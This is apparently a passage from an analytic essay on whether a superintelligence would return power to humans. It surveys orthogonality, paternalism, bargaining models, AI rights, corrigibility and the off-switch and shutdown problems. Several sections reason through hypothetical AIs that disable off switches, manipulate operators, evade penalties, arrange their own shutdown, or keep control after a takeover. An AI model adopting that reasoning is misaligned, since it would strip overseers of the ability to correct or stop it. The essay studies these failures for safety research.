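Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that the usual case for fearing superintelligence uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. A chess program is intelligent in the sense that it finds good moves towards a fixed goal. To threaten anyone, it would have to think about things outside the game, such as electricity, money and people. An adult playing chess with a small child also thinks about things outside the game, and may decide to lose so that the child enjoys it.

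Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligent Go program that can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but never "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". They see no good reason why a mind that can have the first thought couldn't have the second. That seems right, but the program could have both thoughts and act only on the first, because only the first helps it win. Müller and Cannon accept that moral insight without moral motivation is possible, but they say that anyone who relies on this possibility needs to argue for it, which Dung's paper largely does.

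In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) argues that an AI with a general understanding of the world might change its final goal as it learned, partly because it could come to understand the goal differently. If a machine built to make paperclips has used up all the paper and all the people who might clip it, it may no longer count the objects it makes as paperclips, and it will then stop making them. Goals can also rest on mistaken theories. An AI told to collect phlogiston, which chemists once believed escaped from burning things, would have to work out what those chemists would have wanted had they known better.

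Totschnig also argues that such an AI would see that a goal needs some value to justify it, and would adopt only goals it considered valid. This part is less convincing, because people can learn that their taste for sugar came from evolution and has no deeper justification, and still want sweet food.

Totschnig concludes that people need not fear a paperclip machine, but that they also cannot expect to keep a superintelligence under control. Nor could they rely on it to keep any wish it had to return power. An AI that took over in an emergency and sincerely meant to give control back might change its mind before the emergency ended.

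Even if a superintelligence followed moral truth, it would step aside only if that truth favoured human self-rule. Müller and Cannon see some arguments for the view that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't advocate it. Suppose someone gives a 70% chance to each of four steps, assuming the earlier ones hold: moral truths exist, the machine discovers them, it cares about them, and they require it to give power back. The chance of all four is then about 24%.

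### If it governed better than people

Suppose the training went well, and the superintelligence is good by any ordinary standard. It then faces the problem of paternalism, as human rulers do. Paternalism means interfering with people against their will for their own good, as a state does when it makes drivers wear seat belts. The superintelligence could do this in every part of life, and it would usually be right about what was good for people.

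In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that a person's own good is never enough to justify coercing them. One of his reasons was that people generally know their own circumstances best. A superintelligence might know those circumstances better than they do, which would make this reason much weaker. Mill also thought that people develop judgement by making choices, much as they develop muscles by using them, and this reason would still hold under a perfectly informed ruler.

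Mill denied this freedom to children, and also to whole societies that he considered backward, for which he thought despotism legitimate if it aimed at their improvement. He had spent his career at the East India Company, which ruled much of India. A superintelligence might think of all humanity as Mill thought of those societies, and be just as sure of its good intentions.

Bales describes a view of domination on which even a superintelligence that never interfered would dominate people. The philosopher Robert Sparrow has made this objection to friendly AI. Rendall and colleagues cite a reply by Morgan Luck, who suggests that being dominated by a friendly AI "might not be so bad" and draws a comparison with God. Many believers think God could overrule them at any moment and don't feel less free for it. Some also say a good God permits evil because human freedom is valuable enough to justify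 it. If they are right, a good superintelligence might have a similar reason to hold back.

### A war it could stop

Suppose two countries are days away from war over a disputed border. A superintelligence puts the chance of war at 80% and the likely deaths at two million, so the expected toll is 1.6 million. It has shown both governments how the fighting would probably end. This might have prevented the war if both had overestimated their chances of winning, which Rendall and colleagues mention as one way wars could start. But both leaders understand the forecast and still intend to fight. The only remaining way to prevent the war is to lock both armies out of their weapons and ignore every order to let them back in. The superintelligence expects 10,000 people to die in the resulting unrest.

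If only welfare matters, the superintelligence should intervene, because it would save about 1.59 million lives on average. The same reasoning applies to the next war, and to bad health policies and dangerous roads, so it may never return power. Someone who holds this view could still argue for returning power because of long-term harms, such as people forgetting how to settle their own disputes. But the superintelligence would weigh those harms too, and it might find ways to reduce them while staying in charge.

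If autonomy matters most, a lot depends on who chose the war. Conscripts and families in the path of the bombing mostly didn't, so stopping the war might protect more freedom than it took away. If both populations had debated the war and voted for it, the case for interfering would be much weaker, though the children who would die had no vote. The superintelligence might then look for a smaller intervention than the lockout, such as shielding the cities and helping anyone who wanted to leave, while letting willing soldiers fight. Once the fighting was over, it would have no reason to keep control.

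A third view concerns who has the right to decide. On democratic accounts of authority, governing well doesn't by itself give anyone the right to rule, which has to come from a procedure in which people have a say. A passer-by may pull apart two strangers fighting in the street, but that doesn't entitle her to run the street afterwards. The superintelligence would therefore need a mandate, perhaps a treaty that let it stop wars for ten years and do nothing else. Without one, it could at most step in to stop violence, as the passer-by did. Even a treaty would give it little authority if it had talked everybody into signing.

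The philosopher Joseph Raz offered an account that would give a superintelligence much more authority. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that an authority is normally legitimate if people would act better on the reasons they already have by following it than by using their own judgement. A superintelligence might pass this test on almost every subject. Raz made an exception for cases where deciding for oneself matters more than deciding correctly. Choosing whom to marry is probably such a case, and choosing a form of government may be another. A war that would kill two million people is much harder to put in this category.

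All of these views could allow the superintelligence to stop the war. On the autonomy and democratic views, it should then give power back, but on the welfare view it should keep power for as long as it governs better than people would. This is worrying because welfare is probably the easiest of these values to turn into a score for a machine to maximise.

### What people would want on reflection

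In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and were more the people they wished to be. This seems to avoid paternalism, because the machine would carry out people's own wishes. In the war example, it might conclude that both populations would want peace if they were calmer and better informed.

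However, the superintelligence would still be overruling real people based on what wiser versions of them would want. Isaiah Berlin warned in 1958 that rulers who claim to serve people's "real" selves can use that claim to ignore what people actually say. A superintelligence might make the claim honestly and even be right, but people couldn't check it without knowing more and thinking faster than they do.

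People's considered wishes may also include being in control. Throughout history people have tried to gain more power over their surroundings, health and future, and many would resent losing it even to a kind ruler. If the wish for control survived reflection, a superintelligence that stayed in charge to give people what they wanted would deny them one of the things they wanted. People do sometimes give up control gladly, as when they go under anaesthetic, but they expect it back when they wake. The wish to be able to take control back therefore seems more likely to survive reflection than the wish to make every decision.

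Nobody could write down humanity's considered wishes in full today, because people learn what they want partly by trying things. Most people in feudal Europe would have struggled to imagine a good society without lords. A wise superintelligence might therefore leave people room to change their minds, unless it thought it could predict what they would eventually want.

### A trillionth of the Sun

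A superintelligence might care about people only slightly. Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that if it didn't care at all, it would destroy them because, as Yudkowsky remarked, they are made of atoms it could use for something else. In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Soares argues that a machine won't care about love, beauty or the happiness of other minds unless somebody manages to build it that way.

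Paul Christiano objected in the comments on that post. He doubted that an AI would care so little about people that it would kill them all. Humans care at least a little about what weak creatures such as cows want, and he thought it plausible that AI would be at least somewhat kind in the same way. Very slight kindness might be enough, because keeping people alive could take so little of an AI's resources. He thought that a trillionth of those resources, spent on people's wishes, could give everyone now alive a long and happy life.

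A trillionth of the Sun's output is about 380 trillion watts, roughly 20 times what humanity uses. A machine that controlled only the Sun and set aside that much for people could keep them comfortable somewhere, but it would not leave the Earth its sunlight, which is about 450 times as much. If it controlled more than about 450 such stars, a trillionth of their total output would cover all the sunlight the Earth receives.

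Soares accepted that people might well enjoy the future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on their preferences in precisely the right way, but he doubted that it would. An AI that simply granted wishes, for instance, could do great harm to anyone who wished carelessly. Even Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%. He thought people might die in the struggle for control, or because the AI wanted something else more than it wanted to spare them. He also thought it could care about people in ways that conflicted with what they wanted.

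The way humans treat animals gives some support to both men. Many shoppers pay extra for eggs from hens that can go outside, yet farms kill more than 70 billion chickens a year. Christiano has a good reply to anyone certain that a misaligned AI would kill everybody, but our treatment of chickens shows that slight concern can achieve very little when it conflicts with another goal.

Slight kindness is even less likely to make a superintelligence give up power than to make it look after people. Suppose it would lose a trillionth of what it wants by looking after people, and half by giving them the final say over everything. It would have to care about people half a trillion times as much to give up power as to look after them. It might still share power because it had something to gain, rather than out of kindness.

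Mountain gorillas already get some of this treatment. Thanks to decades of protection, there are now more than 1,000 of them. Rangers guard them and vets treat their injuries, but humans decide where the parks end. People in a similar reserve might live very well and elect their own leaders. By the trustee test, they might even have the final say there, but the superintelligence would still decide what happened everywhere else.

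### A mother's care

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, proposed giving AI systems something like maternal instincts. He said the only model he knew of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one was "a mother being controlled by her baby". He admitted that he didn't know how to build AI with such instincts.

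The proposal is consistent with the orthogonality thesis. Mothers love their babies because evolution favoured parents who cared for their young, not because mothers are more intelligent than babies. Developers would have to find some other way to produce that care in a machine.

A baby also has less control than Hinton's phrase implies. It can get its mother out of bed at three in the morning, but it can't make her hand over a knife. If an AI treated people this way, they could expect it to respond to their distress but overrule them whenever it thought they were in danger.

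Parents eventually give up power mostly because their children grow up. A teenager learns to drive, earns money and can leave home, and the law ends parental authority at about 18 whether or not the parents approve. Humanity might never catch up with a superintelligence and could not move out, so a superintelligence acting as a parent might never reach the point of stepping back. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li disagreed with Hinton at the same conference and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

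An adult with a lasting intellectual disability may be a better comparison than a baby. Courts used to give guardians almost complete control over many such people. The United Nations disability convention of 2006 instead recognises that disabled people have the same legal capacity as everyone else, and requires states to give them the support they need to use it. A supporter might explain a lease in simple terms and then accept the person's decision about whether to sign, even though the supporter understands the lease better.

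A superintelligence with this attitude could return power without waiting for people to become its equals. But many countries still let guardians make decisions for people with very severe disabilities, and every human might seem that disabled compared with a godlike intelligence.

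## When a stronger party shares power or gives it to others

A superintelligence that cared nothing for people might give up power if it gained more by doing so. In the inequality P + H ≥ K − C, H would be zero, so people would have to make power hard to keep (a high C) or make their own rule useful to the AI (a high P). Weaker parties have sometimes won concessions from human rulers in these ways, but they have often struggled to make them last.

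### Promises from a party that is growing stronger

War destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so there should usually be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains why rational enemies may fight anyway. One reason is the commitment problem, in which nobody can make a side keep its promise once it would gain by breaking it.

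Suppose people and an AI are dividing a future worth 100 points, and each side would lose 20 points by fighting. People would have an 80% chance of winning a fight today, so they can expect 80 − 20 = 60 points from fighting, and the AI can expect 20 − 20 = 0. A peaceful split of 70 to 30 would be better for both. But in a year the AI would have a 90% chance of winning. People could then expect 10 − 20 = −10 points from a fight, so they would accept almost nothing, and the AI would have no selfish reason to give them more. Even if the AI sincerely offered them 70 points today, it couldn't bind itself to keep the offer once it was stronger, so people who understood this would have a reason to attack now.

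Fearon argues that the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. German leaders in 1914 feared that a stronger Russia would get its way in the Balkans, which made them more willing to risk war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this reasoning to states, which might fight to stop a rival from building superintelligence first.

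The rising side has the opposite incentive. In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out that the standard models predict rising states will keep the peace while their power grows, although Germany and Japan entered the Second World War while weak and rising. An AI that expected to become stronger would likewise have a selfish reason to behave well for now.

Even small concessions can be dangerous if they make the recipient more powerful. Powell (2006) finds the same basic mechanism in preventive wars and in disputes over such concessions. In 1939, for example, Stalin demanded tiny islands from Finland, which refused largely because it expected him to use them to press for more. Letting an AI run its own data centre could be a similar concession.

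Fearon suggests that a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving away some of the sources of its new strength. An AI could, for instance, leave chip factories and power stations in human hands so that it still depended on people. But it would have a selfish reason to do this only while people could still stop it.

### Why elites extended the vote

Britain gave more men the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, although its elite could expect poorer voters to raise taxes. Taxes did rise, from about 8% of national product in 1867 to about 19% in 1927. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that elites in several countries extended the vote mainly to prevent revolution. A promise of money wouldn't have been enough, because the elite could stop paying once the danger had passed. The vote let poorer people set taxes themselves in later years.

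Suppose a revolution would bring each poor family £40 a year, and the elite could afford to pay each family £60. If revolt is possible in only one year out of ten, and the elite pays only in those years, families can expect an average of about £6 a year. That is less than a revolution would bring, so they will revolt when they get the chance, unless they get the vote. If revolt is possible in nine years out of ten, they can expect about £54, so payments alone will prevent a revolt.

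A frequent threat can therefore make an elite less likely to share power. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party at the time, created a welfare state rather than extending the vote. In their model, an elite that never faces a threat concedes nothing.

People could threaten to cut off an early superintelligence's electricity, refuse to make its chips or attack its data centres. They would lose most of this leverage once it had its own factories and robots. Their threat would probably be strong but temporary, and the model suggests that the weaker side should then insist on lasting power instead of payments.

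The model also assumes that an elite can't take the vote back. This is a reasonable simplification for Victorian Britain, where new voters could organise and resist, but a godlike intelligence might cancel an election as easily as it had allowed one. People would need a concession that would still be difficult to reverse once they could no longer threaten the intelligence, and it is hard to think of one that would bind a being so much stronger.

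Fear of revolution may not be the whole explanation. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, pressure from the middle class, and competition between elite factions for new supporters probably also contributed, especially to votes for women. Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why did the elites extend the suffrage*, argue that much of the British elite stood to gain from reform, because a wider electorate gave politicians a reason to spend on public goods instead of favours for small groups. A superintelligence would gain in this way only if people governed better than it did in some respect it cared about.

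### A game between people and AI

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving capable AI systems a selfish reason to keep the peace by letting them make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. *From Conflict to Coexistence* describes their paper as one of the first formal models of conflict between people and AI.

The model starts from current law, under which an AI is its maker's property. If its goals differ from its owner's, the owner has a reason to shut it down or retrain it, and it has a reason to prevent this. Each side can attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently, or leave the other alone. Salib and Goldstein use these illustrative payoffs:

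| Without rights | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000, although they could have had 3,000 each.

Giving AI systems only a right not to be deleted would not reliably prevent conflict between them and people. People would lose roughly as much from such a right as the AI would gain, so they would be tempted to withdraw it later, and the AI would know this. A contract not to attack wouldn't work either, because a successful attack would leave no court in which to sue.

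Courts could enforce smaller deals, such as an AI designing a vaccine in return for computing time. In the model, each deal is worth 3 to each side, and the two sides can keep making deals as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned 5,001, which is more than it could have gained from a successful attack.

| With property and contract rights | People attack | People keep trading |
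|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI keeps trading | AI 0, people 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

The AI should now trade if it expects people to trade, and attack if it expects them to attack. This is the same kind of trust dilemma as the race between states. Suppose trade is worth 6,000 to each side in total, and let p be the chance that the other side trades. Trading is worth 6,000p on average and attacking is worth 5,000p + 1,000(1 − p), so trading is better if p is above 1/2. If trade is worth 20,000, p only has to be above 1/16. Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights before AI systems are dangerous, partly to show that people intend to cooperate.

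The model leaves out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein think that including it would generally just mean that more deals were needed, but with steep enough discounting, no number of deals would be enough. If each deal is worth a fraction d less than the one before, the total can never exceed 3/d, so it reaches 5,000 only if d is below 0.06%, or about 20% a year at one deal a day. A patient AI could easily meet this condition, but one that expected its owner to replace it within months probably couldn't.

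In Fearon's example of two gunslingers, each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and meeting every day for years doesn't make them safer, because a dead man can't retaliate. Salib and Goldstein avoid this result by making long-term trade worth more than victory. They fix the value of victory at 5,000 while the value of trade keeps growing. But an AI that had won could also go on producing for centuries, with the whole planet's resources. If it could win with little loss, trade would be better for it only if people added more to its output than they used up.

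### When the AI becomes much stronger

Salib and Goldstein claim only that rights would help with AI systems of moderate power, a wide range around human level. People can control weaker systems without giving them rights. With the strongest systems, they write, "We are dead either way," because those systems would have nothing to fear from a war and nothing to gain from trade.

In their account of bargaining, the terms of a peaceful deal depend on what each side could expect from fighting. If a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would win half the time, each can expect 40% from fighting. That leaves 20% to bargain over, so a peaceful deal would give people between 40% and 60%. If the AI would win 99% of the time and the war would destroy only 1%, a peaceful deal would still be possible, but it would leave people with only about 1% to 2%.

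Salib and Goldstein suggest some ways to preserve the balance. An AI that owned property would have something to lose, so courts could fine it for improving its own abilities without human oversight. People could also build a "dead hand", a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI tried to take over. The system would work much like the threat of revolution, but it would fail once the AI could disable it or make its own chips.

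In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) opposes making AI systems legal persons at present, because companies could use them to avoid responsibility. If a self-driving car were liable for its own crashes, for example, victims might win damages from a machine that owned nothing. The AI systems Salib and Goldstein describe could own property, which partly answers this objection, though a company could still leave them with very little. Chesterman adds that the question may eventually become whether AI recognises people under law. If no human court could compel a superintelligence to pay its debts, it would honour its contracts with people only if it chose to.

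A superintelligence could trade successfully with people for centuries without ceding control of anything it cared about.

### What people could sell

People might still have something to sell to an AI that was better than them at everything. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who charges $1,000 an hour and pays an accountant $300 to do her tax return. She could do it herself in half an hour, but she could earn $500 in that time. The accountant has a comparative advantage, meaning he gives up less by doing the job than she would.

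Suppose an AI can use either a robot or a person to repair its servers. Directing a robot through a repair takes six minutes of server time, in which the AI could have done 100 units of research. A person takes an hour but couldn't have used that hour for useful research. The AI therefore gains by paying a person anything worth less than 100 units. If it became a thousand times better at research and no faster at repairs, it could pay up to 100,000 units. This is why Salib and Goldstein think trade could survive a very large gap in ability.

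But comparative advantage shows only that both sides can gain from trade while both exist. Those gains may be smaller than the resources needed to keep one side alive. A person who does eight repairs a day saves the AI 48 minutes of server time. The average person uses about 55 kilowatt-hours of energy a day, enough to run a ten-kilowatt server for five and a half hours. If the AI were short of energy and could take the worker's share, it would gain more than four and a half hours of server time a day by letting the worker die.

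Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to "let humans starve in the dark". If it had plenty of energy but too few chips, it would have more reason to hire people, who don't need advanced chips to live. Salib and Goldstein suggest that a powerful AI could solve an energy shortage by building fusion reactors. But it could presumably also use the extra energy to make more chips, so people couldn't count on a chip shortage to keep them employed.

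After engines spread, horses could still pull carts, but for most owners their work no longer paid for their feed and stabling. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960. If AI made human work unprofitable in the same way, people, unlike horses, could live on rent and profits from the land and companies they own, but only if the AI respected their property.

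In *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence wouldn't spare the Earth's sunlight just because the amount is small. The Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. If a superintelligence had surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for the Earth would be like the businessman Bernard Arnault giving someone $77 of his $170 billion, and Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who would like it. People could try to buy the sunlight, but they would need to offer something the AI wanted and couldn't get for less elsewhere.

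The comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks a stronger party will always give away what it would barely miss. But Arnault's family and company pledged €200 million to restore Notre-Dame after the 2019 fire, so very rich people do give large sums to things they value. Whether the AI left the Earth its sunlight would depend on whether it valued people or something they had.

### A world divided among AIs

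If no AI gained a decisive strategic advantage, several might divide the world between them. If a war between two equally strong AIs would destroy a fifth of everything, each could expect 40% from fighting, so each would prefer a peaceful split that gave it half. But the AIs might include people's land and energy in what they divided.

Fearon mentions an old practice called compensation, in which one great power's gains entitled the others to gains of their own. Russia and Prussia divided Poland this way in three rounds between 1772 and 1795, with Austria joining in two of them, until none of it was left. By contrast, the great powers guaranteed Belgium's neutrality in 1839, partly because none of them wanted another to control it, and the arrangement lasted until Germany invaded in 1914.

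Rival AIs might leave humanity independent, as rival European powers left Belgium, if each preferred that to control by a competitor. People would also be safer if their support could decide a contest between AIs. In 1867 Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives, competing with the Liberals, passed a larger extension of the vote than the Liberals had proposed the year before. Rival AIs might likewise offer people rights in return for their labour, factories or votes. If the AIs needed none of these and could enforce agreements among themselves, perhaps by inspecting one another's code, they could leave people out of those agreements.

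Yudkowsky doesn't think several superintelligences would leave Earth its sunlight if none of them cared about people. This seems right, and competition could make things worse, because an AI that gave up resources might fall behind its rivals. But a single AI that did care could make a large difference. The others would lose very little by leaving Earth its sunlight, so that AI could compensate them for doing it.

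If each of five AIs had an independent 10% chance of caring enough, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. AIs trained in similar ways would probably share many faults, so the advantage of having five would be smaller. Salib and Goldstein also point out that copies with identical goals may act as a single party, so a thousand copies might protect people no better than one. Each additional rival could also increase the risk of a war that people wouldn't survive.

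### Handing power to a successor

A superintelligence might also transfer power to a more capable AI it had built. It would then face its own alignment problem, because the successor might not share its goals. Salib has argued elsewhere that AI systems with their own goals may therefore have reasons not to improve themselves rapidly.

Suppose an AI expects to achieve 60% of what it wants by staying in charge. A successor would achieve 90% of it if it shared the AI's goals, and none if it didn't. The AI should hand over power only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the successor shares its goals. If it could achieve 89% by itself, it would have to be about 99% sure. But if a rival was about to defeat it and it expected to achieve only 10%, being 12% sure would be enough. Competition could push an AI to give power to a successor it barely trusted, much as competition pushes people to build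 AI systems they don't fully understand.

People would have to worry about the successor too, since it might not keep promises that the earlier AI had made to them. If each new generation had a 99% chance of keeping a promise to leave people in charge, the promise would have only a 37% chance of surviving 100 generations. With a new generation every month, 100 generations would take just over eight years.

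### Stronger minds elsewhere

A superintelligence might hold back because it thought it wasn't the strongest party in the universe. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) suggests that there may be norms based on the preferences of a "cosmic host", or on agreements within it. The host could consist of very advanced civilisations or superintelligences elsewhere. Bostrom argues that people may have moral and prudential reasons to build an AI that respects these norms.

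Every civilisation might one day meet a stronger one, so many might support a norm of sparing the weak. An AI that feared losing everything for breaking such a norm would leave the Earth its sunlight if the chance of punishment were above one in 2.2 billion, because the sunlight is worth so little to it. But if giving people the final say meant giving up half of what it wanted, it would agree only if the chance of losing everything by refusing were above one half.

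These figures are based on the assumption that the host would be on people's side. Bostrom warns that insisting on human norms at all costs could be arrogant, so a good cosmic citizen might conclude that people shouldn't have the final say. *What can we say about the cosmic host* argues that the idea depends on poorly grounded assumptions about what superintelligences and aliens would want and whether they would come to think alike. Nobody has found evidence of an alien civilisation. If a superintelligence looked and also found none, it might still treat people well as a precaution, but it would have little reason to give up the planet.

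## Designing a system that yields to human correction

A superintelligence with no moral or selfish reason to give up power might still give it up if its makers had built it to. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, although most goals would give it a reason to resist. They require at least four things of it:

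- It tolerates, and preferably helps with, attempts to change it or turn it off.
- It does not manipulate or deceive the people in charge.
- It repairs safety measures such as a shutdown button if they break, or at least tells people about the fault.
- It preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes itself, and builds new systems only if they are corrigible too.

The ban on manipulation may be the hardest of these requirements for a godlike intelligence to obey. If it could write a thousand accurate summaries of a problem and predict how people would respond to each, choosing which one to show them would come close to making the decision for them.

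### Why an off switch is not enough

Today's simplest systems are easy to switch off because they don't model the possibility of being switched off. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. Whether it shuts down depends only on what people want. A more capable agent could disable the off switch, copy itself to another computer or talk its operators out of shutting it down, so its own preferences would matter too.

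Programmers might try penalising the agent for deceiving people or blocking the switch. Soares and colleagues object that the penalty only gives the agent a reason to look for ways of influencing people that the definition of "deception" doesn't cover. They compare it to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. A better design would not give the agent a reason to resist correction.

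Another idea is to reward the agent for shutting down, but the size of the reward is hard to get right. Suppose an agent expects 10 points if it keeps running, and there is a 50% chance that people will press the shutdown button. It can give up 1 point to make sure they don't press it, or to make sure they do. If shutdown is worth 4 points, the agent expects 7 points if it leaves the button alone and 9 if it prevents people from pressing it, so it prevents them. If shutdown is worth 14, it expects 12 if it leaves the button alone and 13 if it gets someone to press it. The agent might then do something harmful on purpose so that people would shut it down.

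In this example the agent leaves the button alone only if the reward is between 8 and 12. The range narrows as interference gets easier, and for an agent that could manipulate people effortlessly, only a reward of exactly 10 would work.

The philosopher Stuart Armstrong proposed adjusting the reward automatically, so that the agent always expects the same reward whether it is shut down or carries on. Soares and colleagues found two faults in a version of this idea, which they call utility indifference. One is that an agent writing software for construction machinery would not accept even the slightest delay to make the machines obey a shutdown order, because the adjustment would cancel any loss from omitting that feature.

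The agent would also try to have itself shut down whenever it got bad news. Suppose it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails, so it expects 5 points on average. It could build a small arm that presses its shutdown button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only on heads, so the agent would expect 10 points if it kept running, and the adjustment would give it the same 10 points if it was shut down. Because it would expect 10 points either way, it would build the arm. With a larger prize, it might take wild gambles and arrange to be shut down whenever it lost.

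### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) tries to give a machine a positive reason to let people switch it off. The machine's goal is to do what is good for a particular person, but it is uncertain what that is. One possible action is worth U to her, where U may be negative. The machine can take the action at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and let her decide.

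If she is rational and knows what she wants, she will approve the action when U is positive and switch the machine off when U is negative. Deferring to her is therefore worth U or 0, whichever is higher. That is never less than U and never less than 0, so the same is true on average:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Suppose the machine estimates a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 6 − 8 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the machine defers, the person approves the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

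This works because the person's decision gives the machine information. I. J. Good, who first described the intelligence explosion, proved a closely related result in 1967. Under certain conditions, information that takes no time or resources to get never makes a decision worse on average. A machine of this kind would have reason to keep its off switch, just as a doctor has reason to check a test result before operating.

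The result depends on how reliable the person is. The table assumes she gets one decision in five wrong, whether the action is good or bad, and shows what each choice is worth as the machine becomes more certain that the action is good.

| Chance that the action is good | Act at once | Switch off | Defer, if she never errs | Defer, if she errs one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 6 | 3.2 |
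| 95% | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 7.4 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 | 7.9 |

The more confident the machine is that its action is good, the more reliable a person has to be for the machine to defer to her. At 60% confidence it still defers to a person who makes mistakes, but at 95% it doesn't, because she would veto a good action far more often than she would stop a bad one. It would defer at 95% only if she erred less than about one time in ten, and at 99% only if she erred less than about one time in fifty.

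Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that deference is sometimes a mistake. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. But a superintelligence might consider all of humanity as unfit as the toddler to decide when to switch it off.

A machine with no idea what people want is useless, so engineers can't solve this problem by making it as unsure as possible. In the model, this loss of usefulness is larger when the machine has more actions to choose from, so it could be especially large for a very capable system that is kept deferential. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) nevertheless finds that some uncertainty is necessary, because a machine that is certain about what people want will not reliably leave its off switch alone if those people are less than fully rational.

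Even a small chance of misunderstanding a human's answer can make it better for a system not to ask. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adapts an example of Russell's in which an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking her first is worth 40.5. Rob should therefore book without asking if it would mishear her answer more than about 1.2% of the time.

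Neth also doubts that a machine would always value what it could learn from people. Some decision rules that give extra weight to the worst case can favour avoiding information because it might mislead. Even a machine that maximises expected utility may reject free information if it isn't certain it will update its beliefs correctly, and exact updating often takes more computation than any computer can do.

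The machine may also have information that people lack. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that the machine may then avoid shutdown even if the person is perfectly rational, because her lack of that information would sometimes lead her to switch it off. A superintelligence would nearly always have such information.

### When there is nothing left to learn

In the basic game, the machine learns what the person wants only from her decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if it had other sources of information, it might disable its switch, study them and then decide for itself. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* makes this the main objection to relying on uncertainty. An AI that thinks people know more than it does about its proper goal has a reason to obey them, but a better option is to avoid shutdown, learn what they know and then pursue the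 goal itself. If it can foresee doing this, it has a reason to resist now.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI isn't sure what that colour is, so it has something to learn from people, but none of the answers it is considering would lead it to stop making paperclips.

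A defender of the off-switch game can reply that an AI that had learned what people want would also know how much they want to govern themselves. If it still refused to shut down, either people would be better off with it running or it would have made a mistake. This reply is fair if the AI's range of possible goals includes the right one. Arbital's objection is that nobody knows how to guarantee that it does, and people want an off switch mainly in case it doesn't.

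*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a small programming error can make a machine ignore human correction. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider theory behind the off-switch game. In one of Carey's examples, a safe action gains people 1 point, while a risky one gains them 2 or costs them 50, with equal probability. In one machine out of ten, a programming error has turned a minus sign into a plus, so the machine calculates that the risky action will gain people either 2 points or 54. It will take that action even if people order it to shut down.

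The faulty machine does 50 points of damage in 5% of all cases, an average loss of 2.5 points, which is more than anyone could gain by using such machines. If engineers instead hard-code the machine to obey a shutdown order, people can gain 0.9 points on average by asking for the safe action and shutting down any machine that ignores the request. But the danger returns if the machine can find a way to avoid the point where people can give the order.

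Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on as little as possible, such as one small piece of code that engineers have checked thoroughly. This seems right for machines that people can contain. But a superintelligence that could rewrite its own code, or build a successor without that piece, would keep it only if it wanted to.

### Agents that don't mind how long they last

Thornley proved three theorems about why shutdown is difficult, under conditions that look harmless:

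1. An agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to stop people from pressing it, and one that prefers it pressed will try to get it pressed.
2. An agent that distinguishes between outcomes well enough to be useful will usually have one of these preferences.
3. An agent patient enough to be useful will sometimes accept a loss now in order to control the button later, and the more patient it is, the larger the loss it will accept.

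The second theorem is the least obvious. Suppose an agent looks for facts and may discover between 0 and 5 of them in either a short life or a long one, which gives 36 pairs of a short life and a long life. If the agent is indifferent between a short life with 3 facts and a long life with 2, it must prefer that short life to a long life with 1 fact, and must prefer a long life with 3 facts to that short life. Each short life can therefore tie with at most one long life, so there are at most 6 ties. In at least 30 of the 36 pairs, the agent cares which life it gets.

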